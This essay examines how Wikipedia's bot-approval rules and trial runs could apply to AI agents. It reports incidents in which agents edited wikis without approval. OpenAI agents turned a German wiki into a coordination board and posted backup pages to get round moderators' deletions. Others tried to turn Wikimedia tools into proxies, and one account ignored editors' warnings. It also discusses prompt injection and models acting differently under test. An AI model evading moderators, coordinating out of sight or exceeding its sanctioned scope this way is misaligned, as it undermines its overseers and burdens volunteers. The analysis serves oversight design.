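On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent at the Administrators' Noticeboard, where administrators deal with problem accounts. The account, HermeneuticMind, was adding model-written text to a range of articles and ignoring editors' warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through household internet connections. The account never defended its edits; it stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

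Only The Wikipedian describes this episode, and the evidence that HermeneuticMind was an agent is weaker than the evidence for TomWikiAssist. A person who pasted chatbot text into articles, ignored messages and used a proxy service would have left the same traces. The editors could block the account without deciding whether an agent or a person ran it.

### DseWiki and other small wikis

Undeclared agents were active for much longer on DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. The site was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. tbreak (2026), summarising the researchers who uncovered the episode, says that agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May. In June the number of edits rose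 sharply and the agents began to address one another. They used the wiki as a message board, posting answers to their tasks and advice for other agents. OpenAI, which was running the agents, had not intended them to write on the public internet.

Reuters, which broke the story in early September, reported more than 15,000 edits. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale collective, put the figure at about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. That many edits would be routine for an approved bot on English Wikipedia, but DseWiki had been getting about two a year and had very few people to read them.

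Its moderators did notice, and in June they began deleting the agents' pages. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page where the others could continue. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* likewise describes backup pages that agents created to get around a moderator's deletions. Deleting a page does not stop an agent from writing more, and the moderators did not control the agents.

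The activity ended abruptly after visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found out and shut the agents down. That is a reasonable reading of the timing, and Reuters quoted unnamed employees who said they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity.

The evidence for OpenAI's involvement was at first circumstantial. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name, and it gives a moderator nobody to contact. Some 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other customers use. OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed, and it disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web's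 *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It then acknowledged the episode in a public statement and described it as misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow its developers' intentions.

When Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* about a week after the Reuters story, OpenAI had acknowledged only DseWiki. Volunteers had by then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. One volunteer, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases that the DseWiki agents used. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not tell which company, if any, was behind most of them.

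One of the sites was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks, according to Fortune (2026). So few edits are easy to remove once found, but finding them took a volunteer search across the web.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

Reports like these led the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites for agents, concentrating on OpenAI's. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the findings on 5 October 2026. The Foundation attributed the activity to agents it "believe[s]" OpenAI ran, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes this hedge for each finding. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Because the investigation focused on one company, it does not show how many agents from elsewhere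 have visited.

The Foundation published a list of edits it had found on its wikis. The edits did go through, although Greig describes them as attempts that the agents never published. Almost all were tests in areas that general readers do not see, but the rest were more worrying. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that agents changed the configuration of a tool that helps editors with citations, and that the Foundation believes they meant to use it as a proxy to fetch data from other websites.

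The Foundation called the edits unapproved. English Wikipedia's bot policy exempts some edits to test pages, so a few of the tests might not have needed approval. The exemption clearly does not cover changing how a shared tool works.

Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts for its volunteers, as a proxy in the same way. Other agents used it to write notes about their tasks. The Foundation saw no sign that these notes had led to coordination like that on DseWiki, and no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

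The heaviest burden came from reading. The agents crawled millions of pages, made millions of requests to Wikimedia's interfaces for programs, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from the Wikidata database. The Foundation said that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. According to Wikimedia's incident log for 13 May, as cited in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), half of the external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The Foundation has not claimed that the agents caused the outage, and the traffic totals alone cannot show how much of that day's load came from them.

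Even so, the bot rules do least to address this part of the episode. They require approval for programs that edit, but an agent that only reads can put a heavy load on the servers without making any edits to revert.

The Foundation issued its statement nearly five months after the outage. Deckelmann mentioned the effort of investigating the activity and working out who was behind it, and said that the Foundation was already paying for the extra traffic. She asked AI companies to run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how to deal with them.

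### Which mechanisms came into play

Nobody held a trial run in any of these episodes. The table lists where the other three mechanisms came in.

| Episode | Approval | Operator responsibility | Stop controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Jacobs had not applied, and this was the ground for the block | The agent named Jacobs, who later spoke to journalists | A text string, posted twice; a block; removal of talk-page access |
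| HermeneuticMind | No known application | No known operator | Warnings, which the account ignored; a block |
| DseWiki | No known approval process | OpenAI acknowledged the episode after the Reuters report | Moderators deleted pages; OpenAI probably shut the agents down |
| Wikimedia's sites | No approval for the edits; none required for reading | The Foundation attributed the activity to OpenAI in October | None reported |

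## Approval task by task

Jacobs never applied for approval to run TomWikiAssist, so the Bot Approvals Group never had to judge it. Operators normally use the application form for scripts, and most of its questions are easy to answer about a script but hard to answer about an agent that picks its own work.

### Filing a request

On 15 July 2023, an editor called Urban Versis 32 asked to run a script that would add short descriptions, which are one-line summaries of an article's subject, to articles that had none. The request failed, but the archived page, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/UrbanBot 2* (2023), shows what the form covers. The operator gives the bot's function, its programming language, the location of its code, when it will run, and roughly how many pages it will edit, and says whether a person will supervise it. The operator also links to any community discussion of the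 idea.

Wikipedia's bot policy also says that operators should be editors in good standing with experience in the kind of work the bot will do. According to Wikipedia's bot dictionary, anyone may comment on a request, including people without an account. The policy also encourages operators to publicise a request on the noticeboards of the people it affects, because agreements among a few editors on a quiet talk page have often led to disputes once others found out.

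Urban Versis 32 planned to enter a category, such as "Linux distributions" (versions of the Linux operating system), and a description, which the script would add to every article in the category that lacked one. Another editor, Jonesey95, pointed out that the category included Honor, a brand that did not appear to be a Linux distribution. Urban Versis 32 replied that supervision would take care of this, meaning a review of the bot's edits after it had made them. Primefac, a member of the group, noted that over a million pages lacked a description and asked for a better-defined scope. Urban Versis 32 answered that the bot might edit any of those pages but would not edit all of them.

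SD0001 denied the request on 12 October, explaining that Wikipedia's categories are so irregular that a person would have to check each edit before the script made it. The script could ask the operator to confirm each edit, in which case it would count as a tool for a human editor and need no bot approval. Or the operator could check some categories first and file a new request for those alone.

The code was short and deterministic, and anyone could read it, but reviewers could not assess what its operator would type next. They have much the same problem with an agent given a loose goal, except that a model makes the later decisions.

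Group members can immediately approve simple, uncontroversial tasks, or copies of existing ones, without a trial. Operators can withdraw their requests, and the group can close inactive ones.

### What approval certifies

The group asks whether the community wants a task done and whether the program does it soundly, and the answers can differ. For example, a script can run flawlessly while doing something nobody wants.

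The policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one get into trouble even if they drive well, and a licence does not entitle anyone to run people over. This is why administrators could block TomWikiAssist without deciding whether its articles were any good. The comparison is misleading in one way, because a bot approval covers one job, while a driving licence certifies a person's skill and is valid on any road.

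Approval can also depend on whether the community agrees with a bot's method. *Approving Automation* (2020) analysed all 683 requests to run bots on Wikidata between October 2012 and July 2018, most of which proposed to add data from Wikipedia and other internal sources. Some requests for urgently needed bots failed because the community had not agreed on the technical implementation, a disagreement that reviewers cannot settle by testing the code.

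Many Wikipedia editors object to the use of language models. Adair reports that the March 2026 guideline against model-written article text had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. An agent that writes new passages for articles would therefore fail the consent requirement, however good its writing was.

### Changes that normally need a person

Under the policy, unsupervised bots should not make context-sensitive changes, which would normally need a person's attention, because operators generally cannot foresee every case in which the bot would be wrong. Examples include correcting spelling, converting British English to American, and adding a notice that criticises a passage for vague wording. A separate rule bars bots from deciding which categories a person belongs in.

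There are two exceptions. The operator may be able to show that the bot will make no mistakes, for instance because it will run once from a complete list of changes. Or the community may agree to let the bot run unsupervised and accept some errors, as it does for bots that revert vandalism.

This rule is older than the guideline on language models and covers far more of what agents do, because people use agents mainly for work that would otherwise need a person's attention. An agent could qualify for the no-mistakes exception if it prepared all its changes in advance and people checked the list, but then an ordinary script could make the edits. Otherwise, the operator would have to persuade the community to accept an error rate.

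Editors will sometimes approve a program whose criteria nobody wrote out, as they did with ClueBot NG. But ClueBot NG only decides whether an edit is vandalism, so people can count how often it is wrong. They can also easily undo a mistaken revert. An agent with an open-ended task makes many kinds of decision, and a single error rate for all of them would be of little use to the community because it would count a wrong category and an invented source equally.

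### MalnadachBot

A broad approval caused trouble well before editors had to deal with agents. MalnadachBot was a scripted bot that fixed lint errors, which are faulty or outdated markup that MediaWiki flags automatically. Scottywong, an editor who later challenged it, described its history in a discussion archived in Wikipedia's *Village pump (policy)/Archive 179* (2023). The bot's first 11 tasks each dealt with a particular type of error. For Task 12, the operator asked to replace one obsolete piece of markup. Primefac, who handled the request, widened it to cover all lint errors on the site and approved it immediately.

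The most common error was the font tag, an old way of colouring text. Editors had used it mostly in their signatures, so the bot worked through two decades of old discussions, replacing it with the modern equivalent. Browsers still support the old tag, and readers saw no difference, but editors who had once had colourful signatures repeatedly saw the bot's edits in their watchlists.

By February 2023 the bot had made 10.7 million edits. According to the operator, 6.8 million came from Task 13, which blanked the talk pages of inactive unregistered users, and 1.1 million came from the first 11 tasks. That leaves about 2.8 million for Task 12.

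Scottywong argued that Task 12 broke the rule on cosmetic changes, which generally stops bots from making edits that alter nothing for readers. The rule has an exception for "egregiously invalid HTML", and the editors disagreed about whether font tags qualified. Opponents thought it absurd to rewrite millions of old signatures. They argued that no browser maker had announced plans to drop the tag, and that the developers could stop flagging it. Supporters replied that the tag had been obsolete since 2014 and that it was better to replace it before browsers stopped supporting it. They added that anyone annoyed by the edits could hide bots from their watchlist. Most people who commented in the first few days supported the bot.

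Legoktm wanted the clean-up to continue but saw "a serious failure in bot oversight", because the bot had often edited the same page repeatedly to fix different errors. Another supporter said the operator had already paused the bot for some months and changed it to skip any page it could not fix completely in one edit.

Apart from those repeat visits, people complained mostly about what the group had let the program do, not how it worked. The approval covered whatever the software flagged, and Scottywong complained that the wider community had never discussed it, although individual editors had protested for a year. A narrower approval would have let editors argue about font tags before the bot replaced so many. In August 2023 Primefac asked UrbanBot's operator for a clearer scope.

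### What a task description limits

MalnadachBot kept to its task description, which was too broad. A language-model agent could have a narrow description and still act well outside it. Approval is reassuring only if reviewers can judge what the description allows and if the program cannot go beyond it.

A script's code confines it to its task, bugs aside. An agent with a web browser, a command line and the password to a Wikipedia account has no such limit. If its approved task were to repair dead links in articles about Finnish towns, the task description would not stop it from rewriting an article's section on the town's history.

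According to *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), the policies of Libera.Chat, a network of text-based chat channels, assume that a language model may take any action allowed by its harness, the software that carries out its actions. Bots there may not join a channel without permission from the people who run the channel. The meeting therefore reaffirmed that agent software that could even theoretically "wander" should be banned, whatever its operator has told it to do.

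Several operators had emailed the staff believing that the policy did not affect their software. The meeting still decided not to name any programs in the policy, because the staff think that agents and their operators read a list of examples as complete and conclude that they are exempt if they are not on it. A Wikipedia approval that listed what an agent must not do would invite the same misreading, so listing the few things it may do would be safer.

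Even a short list of tools can understate what an agent can do. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent that can run code may give itself new abilities, for example by writing a function that sends email directly instead of using the monitored email tool its operator provided. They add that most agents in companies cannot yet run code without restrictions. Reviewers would have to refuse general-purpose tools such as code execution, or assume the agent can do anything its account allows.

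### When an agent becomes a different bot

Operators may make small changes to an approved bot, such as fixing a bug, without asking anyone. Larger changes call for some discussion, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. The approval required therefore depends on how much the task changes. That works well for scripts, but an agent's operator could keep the task and replace everything else the reviewers examined.

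Community consent and technical soundness are separate questions when an operator changes an agent. If the operator switches to a newer model, the community presumably still wants dead links repaired, so there is no need to discuss the task again. But the trial edits came from the old model. The new one may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not, so the operator should have to repeat the trial. Adding a tool is a bigger change because it expands what the agent can do, and people who were happy with the old arrangement may object.

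Prompts are harder to classify, since a small change of wording may have a large effect that nobody can predict from reading it. How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. An operator could safely change the prompt freely if the agent can only replace one web address with another, but every substantial revision should lead to another trial if the agent can edit whole articles. The policy sets a precedent by expecting operators of bots with administrators' powers to monitor them closely after updating the code.

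An agent's memory can change in every session without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a link-repair agent might note, after one complaint, that editors dislike a certain archive. It would then behave differently from the agent that passed the trial, and its operator may not know why. The operator could wipe the memory after each page, but the agent would then repeat mistakes that people have already pointed out.

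Another option is to keep the agent's prompt and memory on a wiki page, where every change would appear in the page history. The policy already suggests that a bot can take its settings from a page, which administrators can protect against tampering. Protection would be essential, because anyone who could edit the page could give the agent instructions.

### Two imaginary requests

Suppose two operators apply for approval. One has an agent that repairs dead citation links with a fixed set of tools. The other, much as Jacobs did, has told an agent to improve articles it finds interesting. Reviewers would need to know each agent's tools and the worst edit it could make, but the form has no fields for either.

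| | Link-repair agent | Article-improving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Replace dead links in citations with archived copies | Improve articles in whatever way seems best |
| Tools | Read an article, test a link, look up archived copies, replace a dead address with one of the copies | Web browser, command line, full editing access |
| Pages affected | Articles with dead links in their citations | Any article |
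| Sign that the community wants it | InternetArchiveBot already does similar work | None, and the March 2026 guideline bars much of it |
| Worst edit | A citation leads to the wrong archived copy | Almost anything, including a false claim about a living person |

Reviewers would probably first ask the link-repair operator why a script would not be enough. The operator could reasonably answer that the agent can read each archived copy and check that it supports the sentence in the article, whereas a script only checks whether a copy exists. The agent's check requires context-sensitive judgement, so the community would have to accept an error rate. That seems achievable, because people can open a sample of the links and count the bad ones. The agent's tools also limit the harm if an outside page contains text intended to manipulate it. It might pick a poor copy, but it could not insert an advertisement.

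The request to improve articles has a problem in its first field, because "improve" is too vague for anyone to know what they would be approving. The new guideline rules out the most obvious interpretation. Even if the operator promised that the agent would write no prose, it could still delete paragraphs, rearrange sections and change categories.

The operator could avoid the request by having the agent propose edits for a person to make, as SD0001 suggested for UrbanBot. This would satisfy the bot policy, though not necessarily the guideline on text. But checking a million short descriptions at thirty seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a reviewer with too much to read and too little time may approve everything. They would use human sign-off only for actions that some other mechanism has flagged.

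### Limiting what the agent can do

The most promising way to adapt approval is to limit the agent's permissions, so that less depends on its intentions. MediaWiki's account rights are too coarse for this. The operator could build a tool that only replaces links, but it would run on the operator's computer, where the group could not check whether the agent had another way to log in.

Wikipedia already has a better arrangement, which it created for people. Its policy lets editors direct a bot to make edits if the bot publicly names the person who gave the direction, reliably verifies that person's identity, and takes directions only from people with the necessary skill and knowledge. An agent could direct a scripted bot in the same way. The script would hold the editing account and accept only the name of an article, a dead link in it and the archived copy that should replace the link. Reviewers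 could read the script's code and approve it much as they approve bots now, and the agent would need no editing rights.

Approving an agent's work task by task would make that work about as narrow as a script's, but it would not make the agent's choices right. It also would not stop an operator from giving the agent a second, undeclared account. It is unclear how an agent could meet the requirement for skill and knowledge, so the sensible reading is that its operator would have to meet it and would answer for bad directions.

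### Approval at two levels

The policy requires two separate discussions before a bot with administrators' powers, known as an adminbot, can run. The operator, who must already be an administrator, first asks the community whether it wants the task done, in a busy place such as the village pump. Without clear support, the group puts the request on hold or refuses it. The group then assesses the program. If practical, the operator demonstrates the bot in a "dry" run, without those powers. Finally, before granting the rights, a bureaucrat checks that enough people knew about the discussion and agreed.

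The same procedure would suit agents that make context-sensitive changes. The wider community would decide whether it wanted a model to make such judgements and how many errors it would accept. The group would examine the tools and the trial. A similar procedure would probably have prevented much of the MalnadachBot dispute, because editors would have argued about font tags at the start.

Only administrators may run adminbots, so people can't use a bot to gain powers that the community has not given them personally. A useful equivalent for agents could require operators to show a record of doing the same work well by hand, which would turn the policy's existing expectation of experience into a firm condition.

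A second discussion would take more of the volunteers' time and give operators who already find approval slow another reason to skip it. Requiring both would be wasteful for an agent that can only suggest archived copies to a script. The group could reserve the longer procedure for agents with direct editing access, as it does for bots with administrators' powers.

### Rules on sequences of actions

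Some rules depend on what an agent has already done. The check that Kaptein and colleagues propose is a function that can be written as

p = f(A, P, a, S)

where A is the agent, P the path it has taken so far, a the action it proposes next and S the state of the organisation. The result p is the probability that the action would break a given rule. An ordinary permission is a special case in which P makes no difference. Instructions in a prompt do not fit the formula, because they do not evaluate paths at all.

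A rule could require the link-repair agent to open an archived copy before linking to it. Then p is 0 if the path includes opening that copy, and 1 otherwise. A permission could not express this rule, because whether the link is acceptable depends on whether the agent opened the copy first. The rule would ensure that the agent had opened the copy, but not that it had understood it.

Kaptein and colleagues require the rule f itself to be deterministic, so the Bot Approvals Group could read a short list of such rules and tell what they would stop.

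The difficulty on Wikipedia is that most of the agent's path lies on the operator's computer. The intermediary script would solve part of this if the agent had to fetch archived copies through it, because the script could then record which ones the agent opened and apply the rule without relying on the operator. It would still have no record of what the agent did elsewhere. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can also push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated, which is a reason to repeat the trial after adding a rule.

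### Is a narrow agent still useful?

One objection to task-by-task approval is that people use agents because agents can work out for themselves what needs doing. If an operator has to limit an agent to fixing links through a script, a cheaper program might do almost as well.

Where a script can tell the right answer from the wrong one, a model adds expense and variation for no benefit, and reviewers should prefer the script. But the ban on context-sensitive changes has also kept bots from doing a great deal of tedious work that no script can do well enough. A program that could tell from the surrounding text when "Dr. Suess" was a mistake would be useful even if it could do nothing else. Reviewers could limit which changes such a program makes and still let it judge when to make them.

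A bot can also accumulate narrow tasks. MalnadachBot had 13, and an agent could collect approvals in the same way, one for spelling, one for dead links and one for short descriptions. Some of the extra work would fall to the volunteers who review the requests, but each task would have its own approval, tools and error rate, and the community could withdraw one approval without affecting the others.

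The objection is strongest for work that does not divide up like this. Improving Wikipedia's coverage of Estonia involves deciding which articles are missing, which sources to trust and how much space each subject deserves, and these decisions depend on one another. An operator who split the project into separate approvals would lose most of the benefit of giving it to an agent. People do this kind of work on Wikipedia without asking permission first, and other editors judge them by their edits.

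## Trial runs and what they can show

A trial run lets Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group judge a program by its edits before approving it, just as Wikipedia judges human editors by theirs. The rest of an approval request is the operator's description of the bot, but a trial produces real edits that reviewers can check, whether a script or a language model made them. Trials should therefore suit agents well, but it is hard to tell what the trial edits show about the thousands that follow.

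### How a trial works

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a member of the Bot Approvals Group sets the length and terms of a trial. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes. The bot must edit slowly enough for other people to check its work, and because it has no bot flag yet, its edits appear in the watchlists of editors who follow the pages. If problems come up, the group can allow further trials until the community is confident in the bot.

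Wikipedia's bot trials are short. In August 2008 an editor called Kaldari complained on the bot policy's talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008) that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, and suggested holding new bots to about five edits a minute for their first 1,000. Another editor, Carl, replied that trials were typically 50 or 100 edits, which avoided the question of speed, and that operators should test their bots until the code seemed solid.

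Reviewers can learn a lot about a script from so few edits, because it usually has only a few ways of handling a page. Suppose a dead-link bot damages every reference that contains a quotation mark, always in the same way. If a tenth of articles have such a reference, a trial of 50 edits has a 99.5% chance of hitting at least one. Once the operator corrects the code, the bot will not make that mistake on any page. A second trial only has to confirm the repair.

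Trials are much worse at catching rare faults. If one article in 500 contains the troublesome reference, a trial of 50 edits will miss it about nine times in ten. Wikipedia could accept this because the repair lasts no matter when somebody finds the fault.

### The arithmetic for an agent

Nobody can divide an agent's behaviour into a few known cases, so reviewers have to treat its trial as a sample, much as a factory inspector treats a box of light bulbs. Let p be the probability that any one edit is wrong, and suppose that the edits are independent, meaning that a mistake on one page makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of n correct edits in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

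p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the agent's true error rate were any higher, it would complete n edits without a mistake less than 5% of the time. For several trial lengths, the table gives this bound, the chance that an agent that is right 99% of the time makes no mistakes, and the time a person would need to check the edits at thirty seconds each.

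| Edits, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a 99% accurate agent makes no mistakes | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 50 minutes |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% | About 4 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Practically none | 25 hours |

An agent that gets 3% of its edits wrong could still complete a trial of 100 edits without a mistake. At that rate, it would make about 300 bad edits in its first 10,000. To rule out an error rate above one in 1,000, the group would need about 2,995 clean edits. Even an agent that made only one mistake in every 10,000 edits would have about a one-in-four chance of making a mistake during that longer trial.

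The group could accept a few mistakes, but the bound then rises. One error in 50 edits gives an upper bound of about 9%.

Repeat trials are also weaker evidence for agents than for scripts. When a script fails, its operator repairs the fault, so the next trial tests a different program. An agent's operator can reword the prompt and try again, and the second run may be clean by luck. An agent that gets 99% of edits right has about a three-in-four chance of at least one flawless 100-edit run in three attempts. Reviewers should add up the errors from all attempts unless the operator can show that a change removed their cause.

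### Why these figures flatter the trial

The formula assumes independent edits, but an agent's edits probably aren't. An agent that misunderstands how Finnish towns name their districts may make the same mistake in every article about a Finnish town and nowhere else. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent gets everything right or everything wrong within a subject, and that the 50 trial edits cover five subjects. The reviewers then have only five independent observations, and the upper bound is 45%.

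Scripts also repeat their mistakes, which is why a short trial of a script is informative. People can usually tell which pages a script will treat alike, because its code responds to visible features such as a quotation mark. They can't know this in advance for an agent, so they can't be sure a trial has covered every kind of page.

The work may also change after the trial. Operators have good reason to start with easy cases, and an agent that repairs dead links will use up the easy ones first. After a few months it may be working mainly on links whose pages have moved, split or changed their content, cases the trial barely covered. The provider may also replace the model.

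A trial on randomly chosen articles shows how an agent handles ordinary pages, but someone who wants to manipulate it can write a page to do so, and can wait until the agent has been approved. Clean edits on ordinary pages, however many, can't put a limit on this risk. Reviewers would have to test for it separately by planting instructions on test pages and checking whether the agent follows them. Passing would show only that the agent resisted those particular instructions.

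Finally, a model may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. A Wikipedia trial is easy to recognise, since the approval request is a public page that an agent with a web browser could read. A script can also behave differently under test, but only if somebody writes it to, as Volkswagen did with diesel engine software that detected emissions tests. An agent may do so without its operator intending it or knowing about it. The group could reduce the problem by checking a later batch of edits without announcing which ones.

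### What repeated runs have found

Researchers have begun to measure how far one success predicts another. In 2024, Yao and colleagues popularised one such measure, pass^k, with tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Pass^k is the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mehta in which an agent's performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Tau-bench had reported a similar fall on its retail tasks, so the two results may not be independent, and current agents are much more capable than those of 2024. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability, so researchers have to measure reliability separately.

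If the attempts had been independent, each with a 60% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row only 1.7% of the time. Mehta's figure of 25% suggests that it handled some tasks dependably and failed at others nearly every time. That is mildly good news for reviewers, because an agent's mistakes then depend partly on the task and are not purely random. It also means that a trial has to cover many different pages.

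In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents identical requests several times and compared which tools they chose, in what order, and with what arguments (the details passed to each tool). On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. On a wiki, an agent like this would usually test a link, look up archived copies and replace the address, in that order, but it would be less consistent about which copy it chose, and that choice involves most of the editorial judgement.

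Yagubyan suggests using agreement between runs about tools as a sign of reliability, because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. This would not help much with the link-repair agent, which takes nearly the same steps for every link. Its operator would do better to run it several times on each link without saving and compare the copies it picks. When the runs pick different copies, the agent could leave the link for a person. This would multiply the cost of running the agent but save volunteers' time.

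Agreement between runs does not make an edit right, since an agent can choose the same bad copy every time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, concludes that one run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent. Ordinary trials don't show consistency either, because a bot normally edits each page once.

### ClueBot NG and the accepted error rate

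Wikipedia has already approved one bot, ClueBot NG, on the basis of an error rate. Its neural network scores each edit by how closely it resembles vandalism, and the bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, its developers first choose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits that the bot will wrongly treat as vandalism. They then run the network on edits that people have already classified and that were not used in training, and calculate the threshold that gives the chosen rate. The developers describe this rate as a maximum because further rules can cancel some reverts.

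Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) contains the discussion of the bot's November 2010 trial. Crispy1989, one of the developers, first set the false-positive rate at 0.5% and soon halved it to 0.25%. The developer estimated that the bot caught more than half of all vandalism at the lower setting.

An editor called Stepheng3 thought that 0.25% gave too favorable an impression. If a tenth of all edits are vandalism, and the bot catches 60% of it while wrongly reverting 0.25% of good edits, then 3.6% of its reverts are mistakes. At 2,500 reverts a day, that would be 90 good edits undone every day. Stepheng3's figure is the one that matters to somebody reading through the bot's reverts. An operator who quotes an error rate for an agent should say what it is a percentage of.

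Crispy1989 eventually raised the threshold until the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in the test set, and estimated the new rate at approximately 0.1%. By the formula above, 963 clean results leave any rate up to 0.31% plausible, so the test alone could not show that the new rate was below 0.25%. It surely was, because a higher threshold can only reduce the number of reverts, but the 0.1% figure was closer to a guess than a measurement.

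Socio-technologist (2016), a blog about research on Wikipedia, still gives 0.1% as the false-positive rate that editors and the bot's maintainers had settled on. It reports the maintainers' claim that the bot caught 40% of vandalism at that setting, compared with 55% at an older setting of 1%. Wikipedia accepted the lower detection rate so that the bot would revert fewer legitimate edits. On Stepheng3's assumption about how common vandalism is, about one revert in 45 would be a mistake at 0.1%, compared with one in seven at 1%.

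Reverting suits this kind of arrangement because it restores text that was already on the page, so the bot cannot invent anything. The bot messages the person whose edit it removes. That person can make the edit again, and the bot will not revert them on the same article twice in a day.

Mistakes still did harm. Stepheng3 said most of the people affected were newcomers with fewer than ten edits, and feared they would not come back. One unregistered editor whose edit was reverted gave up on the reporting procedure because it was so daunting. In another case the bot undid a person's repair and put an obscenity back into an article. Peter Karlsen, the bot's most persistent critic in the discussion, objected that the developers could not trace such errors to a cause and correct them, and could only offer more training data. An agent's operator would be in a similar position, and often would not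 even control the training data.

Errors are less tolerable when an agent writes text. If it adds a false sentence to an article, no earlier author receives a message about it, because the sentence is new. The sentence may also be fluent and cited, and then an editor has to read the source to find the mistake.

A model's answers also vary more when a question is open-ended. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. Researchers scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as a perfect match. Factual questions, such as those about the paper's publication details, scored 0.921, but the average for all questions was 0.664. The experiment covered only one model and one paper, and similar answers can all be wrong, but the result fits the view that a program that judges edits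 is easier to test than one that writes them.

ClueBot NG also has a threshold that its operators can raise when it makes too many mistakes. An agent's operator can ask it how confident it is, but nobody should rely on its answers before comparing them with the results of many edits that people have checked. That comparison is feasible for the agent that chooses archived copies, because people can mark each choice right or wrong. ClueBot NG is therefore a good precedent for agents with a narrow task like this, but a poor one for agents that improve articles.

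### Staged release in Utah

If no trial of reasonable length can establish a low error rate, the alternative is to keep checking after approval and remove supervision gradually. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app, and the system picks a treatment.

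Nolla's task is narrow. The system can select only from preapproved treatments, which exclude oral drugs, and it does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company's agreement with the state lasts 12 months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Any change to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties.

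Supervision loosens in three stages, but ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, differs from ASCO AI in Oncology on who checks the prescriptions and how often.

| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | A physician approves each prescription beforehand |
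| Up to 500 patients | The system prescribes directly; a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The system prescribes directly; a physician reviews cases daily |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | A physician reviews a sample weekly |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and must get written approval from the state.

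These targets are less demanding than they look. If physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the company would meet the 95% target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. If none of the 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Creams for mild acne presumably cause serious harm far less often than that, so this target would detect only an extremely high rate of harm. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the true figure is 96%, the system would still miss the 95% target by chance about one time in five in a trial of 100 patients.

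The stronger safeguards are that the system can choose only from a short list, a physician sees every case in the first two stages, and checking never stops entirely. Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure, because a physician who reviews a prescription afterward already knows what the system chose and may be inclined to accept it. The first stage at least puts two physicians on each case, if the company's account is right.

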